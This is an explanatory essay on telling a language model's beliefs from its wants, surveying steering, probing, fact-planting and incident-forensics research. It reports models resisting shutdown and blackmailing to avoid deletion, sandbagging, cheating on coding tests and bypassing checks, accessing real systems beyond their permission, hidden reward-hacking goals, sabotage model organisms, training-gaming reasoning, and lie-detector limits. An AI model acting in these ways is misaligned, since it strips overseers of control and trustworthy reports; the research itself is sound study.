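If a model used a single score for every judgement, it should be harder for it to represent something as both true and bad. The closest experiments involve truths that users don't want to hear. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) compares a direction for factual accuracy with one for giving in when a user disagrees. In Gemma-3, steering along the accuracy direction produced more correct answers but did little to stop the model from abandoning them under pressure. Steering along the other direction made the model give in much less often, with little effect on accuracy. The two directions had an average similarity of −0.22. So the model can represent what is true and whether to please the user largely separately, at least in the attention heads studied. But the model may not represent a truth as bad just because the user dislikes it.

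However, Sturgeon and colleagues found evidence of a link between the true and the good in models with emergent misalignment. Training these models on a narrow kind of harmful answer, such as bad medical advice, makes them malicious much more widely. In Llama 3.3 70B, the representations of false statements that denied historical atrocities or endorsed the people responsible moved 0.28 of the way towards "true", although the training had not mentioned these events. Those of neutral falsehoods barely moved. If a change in what a model favours also changes which claims it represents as true, the true and the good could share a signal.

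The model may instead have acquired new beliefs along with new values. When tested on false statements, it defended them 56% of the time and used them in later reasoning 82% of the time, as it might if it believed them. Statements endorsing the people responsible are also partly value judgements, so a higher score for them could reflect approval.

To separate these possibilities, an experimenter could vary truth and goodness independently, as Cho and colleagues did with morality and grammar:

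| | Welcome | Unwelcome |
|---|---|---|
| True | Smallpox no longer spreads among people | Untreated rabies is almost always fatal once symptoms appear |
| False | One pill cures every kind of cancer | Drinking a glass of clean water is usually fatal |

The model should first judge all four statements correctly. A reading of belief should then give high scores to the two true statements in the top row and low scores to the two false ones in the bottom row. If the rabies statement scored well below the smallpox statement across many such pairs, goodness would be affecting the reading. The model's upcoming answer couldn't explain the difference, because it would be "true" for both.

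## Changing a belief without changing a want, and the reverse

Interventions give stronger evidence than probes because they test what a state does. But a single successful intervention doesn't show that belief and want are separate.

Neurologists face the same problem when they study brain damage. People with Broca's aphasia speak with effort and without proper grammar, but they still understand others. That alone could just mean that speaking is harder than understanding, so damage to a single language system would affect speech first. Wernicke's aphasia, in which people speak fluently but make little sense, doesn't fit that explanation. *Bridging Brains and Models* (2025) describes the contrast as strong evidence that the brain processes grammar and meaning separately.

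*Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026) reports a double dissociation of this kind inside language models. One intervention rotated the activations and the other changed their length, and both moved them the same distance. Rotation damaged text prediction up to 42 times as much as changing the length did. Changing the length did more damage to subject-verb agreement, lowering accuracy by 20.4%, compared with 1.6% for rotation. Matching the distances matters because moving the activations further in one intervention than in the other can produce a difference that is weak evidence about the model.

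Because a choice depends on both beliefs and wants, the experimenter also has to measure each one separately, as with the agent at the two doors.

### Judging a request harmful and refusing it

The closest thing to a double dissociation between belief and want comes from work on refusals. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and earlier researchers had found a direction in the activations that controls refusal. They often assumed that this direction also represented harmfulness. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption on Qwen and Llama models.

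Zhao and colleagues read the activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after some markers that the chat format adds. Models usually refuse harmful requests and accept harmless ones, so the researchers couldn't use most requests to distinguish harmfulness from refusal. They looked at the models' mistakes instead.

| Request | At the end of the instruction, its activation resembles those of | At the end of the prompt, its activation resembles those of |
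|---|---|---|
| Harmful, but the model accepts it | Harmful requests | Accepted requests |
| Harmless, but the model refuses it | Harmless requests | Refused requests |

They took a harmfulness direction from the first point and a refusal direction from the second. In Llama 2, the two directions are nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of only about 0.1. Yet adding either one makes a model refuse harmless requests, so counting refusals doesn't distinguish them.

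To separate judging a request harmful from refusing it, Zhao and colleagues asked the model after each request whether the prompt could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" or "No". The correct answer for a harmful request was therefore a word of agreement, and for a harmless one it was a word that usually goes with refusing.

| Request | No steering | Steering along harmfulness | Adding the refusal direction |
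|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| Make a bomb | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No |

In ordinary use, the harmfulness direction makes the model refuse, but in this test it makes the model say "Certainly", so it can't just be making words of refusal more likely.

The results for the refusal direction are harder to interpret. With the cake, the answer stays at "No", and Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model's judgement of harm hasn't changed. But a push towards negative words would also produce "No". The bomb request distinguishes these explanations, and there the refusal direction changes the answer to "No". It is much more likely that the direction forces out a negative word whatever the model judges, which is also how Zhao and colleagues describe its effect, than that the steered model no longer thinks a bomb could cause harm. If so,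 the answer doesn't measure the judgement and can't show that it stayed the same.

Better evidence comes from changes to refusal that don't involve this direction. When Zhao and colleagues retrained models to accept harmful requests, the harmfulness reading hardly changed. Some prompts meant to bypass a model's safeguards also weakened the refusal signal while the harmfulness reading stayed high. On Qwen2, a detector based on that reading correctly classified 75% of prompts that used persuasion, while Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to spot unsafe requests, correctly classified 17.8%. Information about harm therefore remains in the model when it stops refusing, although a reading can't show whether the model still uses it.

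There is no separation in the other direction, since changing the judgement also changes the refusals. We should expect this if refusing depends on the judgement, even when the model's wants stay the same.

### A want or a habit

Whether a request could cause harm is largely a matter of fact, so a model's judgement that a request is harmful looks like a belief. If it is one, it should respond to evidence, so the reading along the harmfulness direction should fall when a user explains that the bomb is a bath bomb. The judgement should also affect other decisions, such as whether to advise a shopkeeper to lock a product away. Refusals and answers to a single question are limited evidence that it is a belief, because the direction might only mark the kinds of request that assistants refuse.

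Two findings count somewhat against that alternative. Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions vary with the type of risk, while refusal directions are more uniform. A post called *harmfulness directions in olmo* traced such directions through the training of the language model OLMo. Directions from late in pretraining, when the model only learns to predict text, steered the finished assistant slightly in the expected way. Directions from later stages worked much better. The model seems to learn part of the concept from text, and assistant training then seems to give the concept more control over what the model does.

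It is less clear that refusing expresses a want. Psychologists call an animal's action a habit if it persists when the animal no longer values the result or no longer expects the action to produce it. The corresponding test for a model is a case where refusing would do harm. Suppose a pharmacist asks which two drugs must never share a shelf. A model that wants to prevent harm should answer, while a model with a habit of refusing whenever dangerous drugs come up will decline. The bomb example suggests a habit, because adding the refusal direction made the model say "No" when a model that wanted to prevent harm would have good reason to say "Certainly", since that answer gives the warning.

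When *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* appeared online, a reader raised a related objection. Replying "No" to a question answers it, the reader said, while a true refusal would decline to answer. The researchers replied that the direction may work at a shallower level, by directly eliciting words of refusal. They said it was an open question whether models represent the idea of declining at all. The experiment may therefore separate a belief from a tendency to produce certain words, rather than from a want.

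### Editing a fact

Steering for truthful answers is similarly ambiguous. Inference-time intervention, a method from 2023, pushes a model's activations in a direction associated with truthful answers as it writes. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) counts it among the methods that show internal directions can reliably control behaviour. If a steered model gives more true answers, its beliefs may have changed, or it may have become more inclined to say what it already believed. The second explanation is more plausible, since a single push can hardly supply the correct answers to hundreds of unrelated questions.

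Steering also affects a model only while someone is applying it. Chalmers distinguishes occurrent attitudes, which are active at a given moment, from dispositional ones, such as a sleeping person's belief that Paris is the capital of France. In a neural network, the activations would encode occurrent attitudes and the weights would encode dispositional ones. To change a dispositional belief, researchers have to change the weights.

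Some methods look for the parts of a network that store a fact and rewrite only those, for example changing the stored temperature for baking a cake from 350°F to 450°F. Earlier evaluations mostly tested whether the edited model could repeat the new fact or draw a simple inference from it. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) used a harder test and found that AlphaEdit, a leading method of this type, did poorly throughout, often planting one aspect or consequence of a fact without the rest. The comparison was demanding for AlphaEdit, because the facts came with several paragraphs of background, which the researchers had to cut into single-sentence edits. But real beliefs also have background, since a baker who thinks that cakes need 450°F also has views about timers, oven gloves and burnt edges.

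### Planting a fact with documents

Slocum and colleagues had more success with synthetic document finetuning. They described a world in which the false fact is true, had a language model write articles, textbook passages and other documents set in that world, and trained the target model on 40,000 of these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. They planted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, usually one at a time. They compared the results with those from AlphaEdit and from a persuasive prompt, the best of 20 that Claude wrote for each fact.

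They measured what they call belief depth in three ways:

- **Generality.** Does the model use the fact where nobody mentions it? For the cake fact, they asked for the code of a smart oven, for safety rules in a commercial bakery, and for an estimate of what bakeries spend on maintaining their equipment.
- **Robustness.** Does the model keep to the fact when a prompt says that its training included something false and asks what it actually believes, or when a second model argues against it for four turns?
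- **Internal representation.** Do truth probes trained on ordinary facts score the planted claim as true and the claim it replaced as false?

Models trained on documents passed most of these tests. They used the planted facts in their code and estimates, and a model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law gave different odds of finding planets around other stars. Telling the models to answer from first principles lowered their belief in the planted facts only slightly. Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, kept its planted beliefs when it reasoned for longer. In one case it acknowledged that 350°F is the common advice but still settled on 450°F.

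How well a fact took hold depended on how plausible it was to begin with. The last column shows the results of a stricter test. The researchers planted 20 true and 20 false facts in a smaller model and searched for any direction that separated the planted falsehoods from truths.

| Type of false fact | Example | Survives challenge? | Does the stricter probe catch it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Mostly | No |
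| Earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to the LIV tour in 2022 | Mostly | 2 of 5 |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Mostly | Yes |
| Obvious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often not | Yes |

The first row is weaker evidence than it looks, because the untrained model also tended to treat those claims as plausible. The "yes" in the lower rows doesn't prove disbelief either, because the stricter probe may have detected the style of the training material. The probe relied partly on features for hypothetical situations and for how normal a text seems, and the synthetic documents contained unusually many words expressing surprise.

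By contrast, a prompted model used the false fact in its work but often dropped it when challenged, as one would expect if it accepted the claim for the conversation without believing it. Yet the ordinary truth probes also scored the prompted claims as true, except for the most obvious falsehoods. These probes therefore can't separate acceptance from belief, even when a few turns of argument can. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) combines prompting with training on documents about many facts, stating the relevant fact in the prompt each time. The resulting beliefs were firmer than those from prompting alone, but the model still dropped them over several turns of push-back.

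A model can also believe a planted fact only partly. The model with the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but then correctly marked it as an error when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

The documents' effect on the models' wants is mostly unknown. In the oven task, the user supplies the goal, a well-baked cake, and the model still pursues it but with a different temperature, as we would expect if only its belief had changed. But none of the three measures covers the model's own preferences, and Slocum and colleagues leave beliefs about what is right or desirable for later work.

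### Moods and characters

Other researchers try instead to change what a model is disposed to do. Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to character traits. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes an automatic procedure that needs only a plain-language description of a trait to find its vector. The procedure averages the model's activations when it shows the trait and when it doesn't, then subtracts the second average from the first. Subtracting the vector from the model's activations suppresses the trait, and monitoring activations along the vector can reveal changes in the model's character.

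Testing whether such a vector leaves beliefs unchanged requires checking the steered model's factual answers, but a score on a general knowledge exam is not enough. A model steered towards malice may do worse because it has lost the facts, because it is misleading the examiner, or because its text is becoming incoherent. An experimenter could check whether the model uses the right fact when doing so serves the malicious character's ends, because the character still needs true beliefs for its own plans.

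Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, report more direct evidence on preferences. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions and averaged the activations for each emotion to get a direction. They then asked the model to choose between pairs of activities from a list of 64 and used its choices to give each activity an Elo score, the kind of rating used in chess. Adding the "blissful" direction to the activations on the words for an activity raised its score by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. Under the usual Elo formula, an activity that the model had picked half the time would win about 77% of choices with "blissful" added and 15% with "hostile" added.

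That looks like a change in wants, but the model may also have lost track of what it was choosing. Sofroniew and colleagues checked by asking it to describe an activity while they steered on the same words. With "blissful" at a strength of 0.3, it called defrauding elderly people "a delightful and heartwarming activity" and talked about bringing them joy. At 0.5, it talked about brightening someone's day and no longer mentioned fraud. The preference experiment used 0.5, so part of the effect may come from a false belief about the activity. Even at 0.3, the model described the fraud as benefiting its victims.

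A coding experiment used much weaker steering. The model had to write a function that adds up a list of numbers, with a speed requirement that no honest solution could meet. Without steering, it cheated in 30% of attempts by writing a shortcut that works only for evenly spaced numbers. Adding the "desperate" direction at a strength of 0.05 raised this to 100%, and subtracting it lowered it to zero. In the transcripts that Sofroniew and colleagues print, the model correctly observes, with or without steering, that Python's built-in function is the fastest general method and that it fails the largest test, but steering changes what the model does next. This is closer to changing a disposition without changing beliefs, though it rests on a few transcripts. When the researchers instead steered the model away from "calm", its output began to include the question of whether it was "supposed to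 CHEAT", which is a belief about what the person setting the task intended.

Steering sometimes changed the model's factual claims. When a user wrote that their paintings predict the future, the unsteered model explained how coincidences can mislead people. With the "loving" direction added at a strength of 0.1, it suggested that the user might have extraordinary intuition. The model may have come to believe this, or it may have become keener to please. Asking it separately, in a neutral question, whether paintings can predict events would help to distinguish the two explanations. The researchers asked one neutral question, "What just happened?", and under all twelve emotions tested, the model's answers still reflected that the conversation had just begun.

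### What else a push can change

Steering can also put a network into a state it never reaches by itself. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) warns of hidden pathways, parts of a network that are inactive on normal inputs but become active and affect behaviour under an intervention.

A small example shows how this could happen. Suppose a network represents an open door as (2, 0) and a locked one as (0, 2), and one unit switches on only when the two entries add up to more than 3. They normally add up to 2, so the unit stays off. A probe with weights (1, 0) separates the two doors perfectly. Steering a locked door by adding twice those weights gives (2, 2), whose sum of 4 switches the unit on. If the model then walks through the door, the cause may be that unit, which plays no part in how the model normally handles doors. Adding (2, −2)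 instead would have produced the normal activation for an open door.

Researchers can guard against this in several ways:

- They can compare altered activations with natural ones. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) did this for interventions on a model's stated confidence. The altered activations had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the originals and nearly the same length. Interventions at a neighbouring token moved the activations about as far but had very different effects on confidence, so general disruption can't explain the result.
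- They can follow the shape of the natural activations. If a model arranged the days of the week in a circle, a straight line from Monday to Thursday would cut through the middle, where no day lies. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) compares straight-line steering with steering that stays on the curve.
- They can use tasks in which a changed state has one correct continuation. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, a model tracks a sequence of moves, and part of the resulting state depends on their order. If someone alters only that part, the next move determines what should follow, so an experimenter can check whether the model really continues from the new state.

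An intervention may also change only what a model says. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) found that different sets of directions control the value a model reports and the value it reasons with, so an intervention can change either one without the other. A steered model might say that a door is open and still plan as if it were locked. Zhao and colleagues' question about harm tests only what the model reports, whereas the smart oven and the bakery estimates test what it reasons with.

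Researchers can easily miss side effects they aren't looking for. Slocum and colleagues noticed that early versions of their models brought up the planted fact in unrelated conversations, and they added the web pages and a marker at the start of each document to prevent this. None of their tests would have detected a change in what the model prefers. Side effects do occur in the other direction, from wants to beliefs. In the models that Sturgeon and colleagues studied, training on harmful advice also moved some false historical claims towards "true".

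### Which combinations researchers have tested

| What researchers try to change | Effect on belief | Effect on want |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | Well tested. Planted facts guide reasoning and survive argument if they are plausible. The harmfulness direction changes a judgement. | Almost empty. Refusals change with the judgement of harm, but they depend on both belief and want, or on habit. |
| Want | Spot checks. The model loses track of an activity under strong steering. A few transcripts suggest that its observations survive weak steering. | Well tested for choices. The preference vector and the emotion directions both change them. |

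A double dissociation requires measuring both beliefs and wants after changing each one, in the same model and on the same subject. Suppose a model prefers giving money to a river clean-up over giving it to a museum. Researchers could train it on documents saying that the clean-up has closed down. The model should then give to the museum, but still choose a clean river over a new gallery if offered either outcome directly. In a second copy, researchers could steer the model towards museums, at a strength that leaves its descriptions of both projects intact, and ask whether the clean-up is still running. This copy should say yes and plan accordingly, but choose the gallery over the river.

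## Telling a mistake from a motive in a misbehaving model

Investigators of an incident start from a harmful action and must work out which belief or want led to it, whereas researchers planning an experiment can decide in advance which one to change. Suppose an AI company finds that its coding agent has deleted the code that monitors it. The agent may have wanted to get rid of the monitor, or it may have been trying to speed up the program without realising what the code was for. As *If we had a misalignment warning shot* points out, the two cases call for different responses. A filter that holds destructive commands until a person approves them should be enough for a confused agent, but an agent that meant to remove the monitor would look for another way to do it.

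The post calls this kind of investigation model forensics. It counts a bad action as misalignment if the model knew it was going against the user's intent, and as a mistake if the model didn't realise it was causing harm. This definition depends on what the model believed about its user, so it doesn't quite match the distinction between what a model believes and what it wants. A model that wanted the monitor gone, and sincerely thought its user did too, would not count as misaligned.

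### Innocent explanations

The post lists ten cases in which alarming behaviour turned out to have a more innocent explanation. In one, models working on maths problems disabled a shutdown mechanism despite an instruction to allow the shutdown, which looked like self-preservation. But the models had also been told to finish the problems, and they stopped interfering once researchers made clear which instruction came first. The clarification worked like the announcement that door A is open. It changed what the models believed about their task, and a model that simply wanted to keep running would have had no reason to respond.

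In two other cases, the model misread its situation. Claude Opus 4.5 made up search results when testers fed it defamatory articles about Anthropic, its developer. It had apparently mistaken the articles for text planted to hijack it, which it had been trained to ignore. DeepSeek R1 underperformed on a maths test after reading that a high score would affect its deployment, and its reasoning shows that it often took this as an instruction to do badly.

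Not all ten explanations involve a false belief. Claude Mythos Preview took overly aggressive actions because its eagerness to complete the user's task outweighed the risks, which is a motive rather than a false belief. In 86% of runs, Claude Opus 4.1 blackmailed people who threatened to delete it. The rate fell to 18% when researchers removed an instruction to consider what the situation implied for the model's ability to pursue its goals. The instruction may have worked by drawing attention to something the model already wanted, and the blackmail that continued without it still needs an explanation.

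The evidence can also fit both a mistake and a motive. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking was told to write a prompt that would improve another model's mathematics, but it often copied answers from the practice questions into the prompt. It stopped when it had to write after each turn whether it was at risk of doing this. The post concludes that Kimi had shown poor judgement, but a model that knew it was cheating might also have stopped when made to write about it.

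Nobody knows how often apparent misalignment is really confusion. The post's ten cases were chosen as illustrations, so they can't be used to estimate a rate. According to the post, close investigation has mostly found benign explanations so far, but the incidents that researchers choose to investigate and publish aren't a random sample.

### Testing a motive by its predictions

In *Model Incrimination*, Singh and colleagues (2026) investigated six environments in which models behave in worrying ways. They first read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting, to collect possible explanations. They then changed the environment in ways that should affect the behaviour under one explanation but not another. Since nobody knows the true motive in these cases, they looked for several independent experiments that supported the same explanation.

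In one environment, Kimi had to add an automatic check to a software library and save its work. The library already contained many errors of the type the check looks for, so the check blocked the save. The instructions required Kimi to fix the errors, but in 13% of runs it found a way around the check. Its reasoning included remarks such as "Fixing the errors would be a lot of work". As *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes, the investigators tested two explanations:

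- If Kimi wanted to avoid effort, it should take the shortcut less often when there are fewer errors to fix. The rate did fall smoothly as the number of errors went down.
- If Kimi mistakenly thought it should leave the errors alone, it should sometimes give that advice when asked about the same situation as an outsider. It never did.

The first result doesn't rule out a mistake, because someone might reasonably think that three old errors are part of the job and 300 are not. The second is more informative, but only if a model judges a situation the same way from outside as it does during a task.

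The investigators next tested whether Kimi knew that its user would disapprove. They let it choose how thoroughly a reviewer would examine its work. A model hiding a shortcut should choose the narrower review more often after taking one, and Kimi didn't. They concluded that its laziness was real but that they had no substantial evidence of misalignment. They cautioned that Kimi might have suspected a test, misunderstood the choice, or been unwilling to cover anything up. The last possibility limits the test considerably, because a model can know that it is breaking a rule and not try to hide it.

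The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) applies the same idea on a larger scale. It varies twelve features of its test environments independently and estimates how much each affects unsanctioned behaviour. It classes six as strategic and six as non-strategic, to test theories about what agents with almost any goal would have reason to do. If a model misbehaves because it is confused, clearer instructions should matter more than what it stands to gain.

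### A belief that suits the task

Mistake and motive were much harder to separate in four real incidents that Anthropic investigated in 2026. Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error meant they did. In July, Anthropic reported that the models seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. It later withdrew this explanation and said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said.

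The most serious incident involved Claude Mythos 5, which repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated. Investigators showed each piece of evidence it had seen to a fresh copy of the model, without the context. The copies judged 79% of these pieces of evidence to be signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 clearly described incoming evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions.

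Part of that gap may be reasonable, because the fresh copies hadn't read that there was no internet access. Suppose reading this makes an agent 99% sure it is in a simulation, and each output it sees is ten times more likely on the real internet than in a simulation. One output moves the odds of a real network from 1:99 to 10:99, a probability of about 9%, so the agent should still think it is in a simulation. But two independent outputs raise the probability to about 50%, and three raise it to 91%. Mythos 5 took hundreds of actions on the real internet, so a strong starting assumption can't easily explain its confidence that it was in a simulation.

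Investigators also replayed the incident from several points with altered evidence. At the point where Mythos 5 committed to its plan, adding hints that the network was real raised the share of runs in which it wrote that the network was or might be real from about 11% to 88%. It still took actions outside the exercise in about 45% of runs, as it did without the hints. When one line of output explicitly stated that the host was on the public internet, Mythos 5 never continued with its original route, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

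A simple calculation shows what these replays can reveal. Suppose an agent values carrying on at 2 minus a penalty, which is its credence that the systems are real times how bad it thinks harming them would be.

| | Agent that thinks the systems are fake | Agent that cares little about harm |
|---|---|---|
| Credence that the systems are real | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| How bad it would be to harm them | 10 | 1 |
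| Value of carrying on at the start | 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 | 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 |
| After hints raise the credence to 0.15 or 0.8 | 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 | 2 − 0.8 = 1.2 |
| After proof that the systems are real | 2 − 10 = −8 | 2 − 1 = 1 |

Both agents carry on at first and ignore the hints. They behave differently only once they have proof, and at that point Mythos 5 mostly stood down, like the agent in the first column. So it doesn't seem to have been indifferent to harm it was certain of. But its credence before then was unreasonably low, and something must have kept it low.

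Anthropic thinks that Mythos 5's drive to finish the task affected how it read the evidence. When investigators paused the transcript and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems, up to 88% of its answers acknowledged the possibility shortly after it chose its plan, but only about 15% did so by its 250th action. When it admitted some chance of harm and they asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission 56% of the time and stopped or scaled back only 7% of the time. In one exchange, it lowered its estimate of that chance from 5% to 1–2%. The question had given it no new evidence about the network, so it appears to have adjusted the belief to fit the plan.

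Habit may also have contributed. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of runs if it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40% if three turns had passed.

Claude Opus 4.7 made a different error. When asked, it said 89% of the time that its target was a real company, but 75% of the time it also said that it had permission to be there. A company with nearly the same name appeared in the fictional exercise. The replays show which belief mattered:

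| What investigators added | Share of runs in which Opus 4.7 acted on the company's system |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% |
| A record showing that the company had existed for years | 67% |
| A banner stating that access was not permitted | 23%, almost all of it only reading |
| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

The banner is the most useful comparison because it mainly informs the model, while the operator's note also contains an order. Opus 4.7 evidently cared whether it had permission and had assumed it did. This false belief can explain its actions but doesn't fully excuse them, because the model had hardly checked, and when investigators asked who had given permission, it conceded every time that nobody had.

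Newer models misbehaved less often in Anthropic's reconstruction of the Mythos 5 incident, and they took severely harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated. They were right, so the result doesn't show what they would do if they mistook a real environment for a simulated one. OpenAI found that some models in its own training reasoned so elaborately about how a task might be graded that researchers struggled to tell whether a model thought it was in a test at all. A model might also correctly recognise a safety test but wrongly conclude that the test rewards following every instruction.

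### Finding a goal that someone planted

When a model misbehaves in real use, researchers don't know the true cause, so they can't check whether their methods found it. To test the methods, they train a model to have a hidden goal and ask others to discover it. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) gave a model the goal of getting high scores from reward models, the programs that rate a chatbot's answers during training. They first trained it on invented documents describing 52 flaws in how reward models score answers, then trained it to exploit 47 of them. Further training discouraged it from admitting what it was doing.

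The model also exploited the other five flaws, which it had only read about. It exploited new flaws described in a prompt too, and did this more than it followed similar descriptions that had nothing to do with reward models. These tests are good evidence of a goal, because a set of 47 habits would not have covered flaws the model had never practised exploiting. But an agent that wants high scores, and believes that a certain feature earns them, has a reason to produce that feature.

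Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three found the hidden goal. Their methods included sparse autoencoders, attempts to provoke revealing behaviour, and searches of the training data. The fourth team could talk to the model but had no access to its weights or training data.

The successful teams found evidence inside the model that was closer to knowledge than to a goal. A sparse autoencoder unit that responds to flaws in reward models shows that the model represents those flaws, but a model that had read the same documents and wanted to warn people about the flaws would probably have such a unit too. The teams still had to combine this evidence with the model's behaviour or training history. Comparing the finished model with a copy trained only on the documents would help isolate the goal, since both would know about the flaws but only the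 finished model would have learned to exploit them.

*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta et al., 2025) released a similar model for others to examine. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart et al., 2026) extended the approach to 56 models with hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or a secret loyalty, that the models don't disclose when asked. An AI agent audited each model with different sets of tools to test how much each tool adds. Interpretability tools sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that generate varied questions for the model.

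Training a model for one narrow purpose often leaves traces that make the purpose easier to find, so a goal that developed during ordinary training could be harder to detect. The benchmark also scores whether an auditor finds the hidden behaviour, which the auditor can do without knowing whether a belief or a want produced it. For example, a model that opposes AI regulation might value free markets, or it might share its critics' values and think regulation would backfire.

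Anthropic has also run a blind audit with three models trained to sabotage the company, for example by deleting data. They generally did so only when used inside Anthropic. The behaviour of a model like this depends on where it believes it is as well as on what it wants, so if it behaves well in a test, that might only be because it was wrong about where it was.

### What a lie detector can detect

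Lie-detection probes are meant to detect when what a model writes doesn't match what it believes. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on Llama-3.3-70B and tested them on deceptive behaviour such as concealing insider trading or deliberately doing badly on a test. With the threshold set to wrongly flag 1% of ordinary conversations, the probe flagged 95% to 99% of the deceptive answers, but the researchers judged that it was not yet a robust defence.

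We can be less sure that the probe measures a mismatch. In one of the two training sets, the same true sentence follows an instruction to be either honest or dishonest, so the label marks only the role the model has to play. The probe may therefore have learned to detect an intention to deceive, or just a dishonest character. Either signal could still be useful, but it isn't a mismatch, and it might not appear when a model lies for an unfamiliar reason.

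*Liars' Bench* (2025), a later benchmark by Kretschmar and colleagues, supports this worry. It contains more than 72,000 honest and dishonest answers, and the lies vary in the model's reason for lying and in what they are about. Existing detectors consistently missed some kinds of lie, especially those that can't be recognised from the transcript alone.

Even a perfect lie detector would not fully reveal a model's motives. Suppose an agent has deleted a company's safety records and someone asks what it did.

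| What the agent believes and wants | What it says | Lie detector |
|---|---|---|
| Thinks the files are junk and wants to tidy up | "I deleted some junk files" | Silent |
| Knows what they are and sincerely thinks the company is better off without them | "I deleted the safety records" | Silent |
| Knows what they are and wants to hide a fault | "I deleted some junk files" | Alarm |
| Knows what they are and wants to protect the colleague who asked for the deletion | "Nobody asked me to delete anything" | Alarm |

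A lie detector should not flag either of the first two agents, because both say what they believe, even though one has made a mistake and the other has a dangerous aim. The last two both lie, but for different reasons. A lie detector can help investigators decide whether to trust a model's account of itself, but they still have to judge the model's aim from the content of that account.

Mythos 5 shows a further limit of lie detectors. If the model knew that its targets were real when it wrote that they were simulated, a detector should have responded. But if it had convinced itself that they were simulated, its statement matched its belief, so a detector would have had no mismatch to detect.

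### Protecting a goal that developers seem to want

In October 2026, Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for deception, reported a case in which a model's beliefs are especially hard to tell apart from its wants. While reading transcripts of routine tests of GLM-5.3, Højmark and Newman (2026, *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*) noticed that the model occasionally thought about how its actions might affect future models. For example, it would reason that if it took a misaligned action now, training might reinforce the action and make similar ones more likely later. Nothing in the tests mentioned training or future models, and nobody had tried to elicit this reasoning.

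They are concerned because a model with bad goals could reason the same way. It could behave well whenever it thought it was in training, so that training wouldn't change its goals, and pursue those goals afterwards. In the GLM-5.3 examples, the model seemed to think the goals it was protecting were the ones its developers intended.

At least two combinations of belief and want would lead GLM-5.3 to avoid a dishonest action that training might reinforce. It might want to be whatever its developers want it to be, and believe that they want it to be honest. Or it might value honesty for its own sake, and believe that its developers approve. The difference would matter if the developers changed their minds about honesty, because only the first kind of model would accept the change willingly.

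An experimenter could test this by telling the model, through a source it trusts, that its developers now want blunt answers instead of tactful ones. If the model wants what its developers want, its reasoning about training should switch to protecting bluntness, but if it values tact itself, it should keep protecting tact, or at least show some conflict. A probe that detected "tact" in its activations could not distinguish the two cases, and neither could a lie detector, since the model would be sincere in both.

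The model might also have no stable want behind the reasoning. Højmark and Newman's best guess is that the reasoning developed during reinforcement learning from elaborate reasoning about tests and rewards. Phrases about protecting good behaviour might then be a pattern that happened to accompany high scores. The reasoning should change what the model does if it is to count as evidence of a want. In OpenAI's examples of similar reasoning from an internal model, the model sometimes avoided behaviour that training could reinforce, and sometimes considered what training might reinforce and went ahead anyway.

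### Turning activations into text

With a probe, researchers can test only for what they think to look for. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) introduced a tool that doesn't require them to decide this in advance. One language model turns an activation into a written description, and a second turns the description back into an activation. Researchers train the two together, and a description counts as good if the second model can use it to rebuild the original activation closely.

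Anthropic used this tool on the Mythos 5 transcript. For 44 of the 234 actions (19%) where the model's reasoning referred to a simulation, the descriptions contained some sign that the environment was real, although the surrounding text did not raise the possibility. A second tool compares an activation with the average activation that comes before a given word. Words of doubt such as "probably" and "perhaps" scored high at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in similar control sentences. Anthropic says these results only weakly suggest that Mythos 5 had doubts it didn't express.

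Some descriptions also seem to report a motive. In 103 of 2,430 answers in which Mythos 5 called its actions harmless, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned rationalisation, with phrases such as "building a justification for continuing". But Anthropic points out that the model was writing an argument that its situation was simulated, so the descriptions might only summarise that text. For the internal research model in another incident, signs of rationalisation appeared in 10 of 210 answers where it carried on and never reliably in answers where it stopped. This comparison doesn't resolve the problem, because a model that stops has no need to write an argument for continuing.

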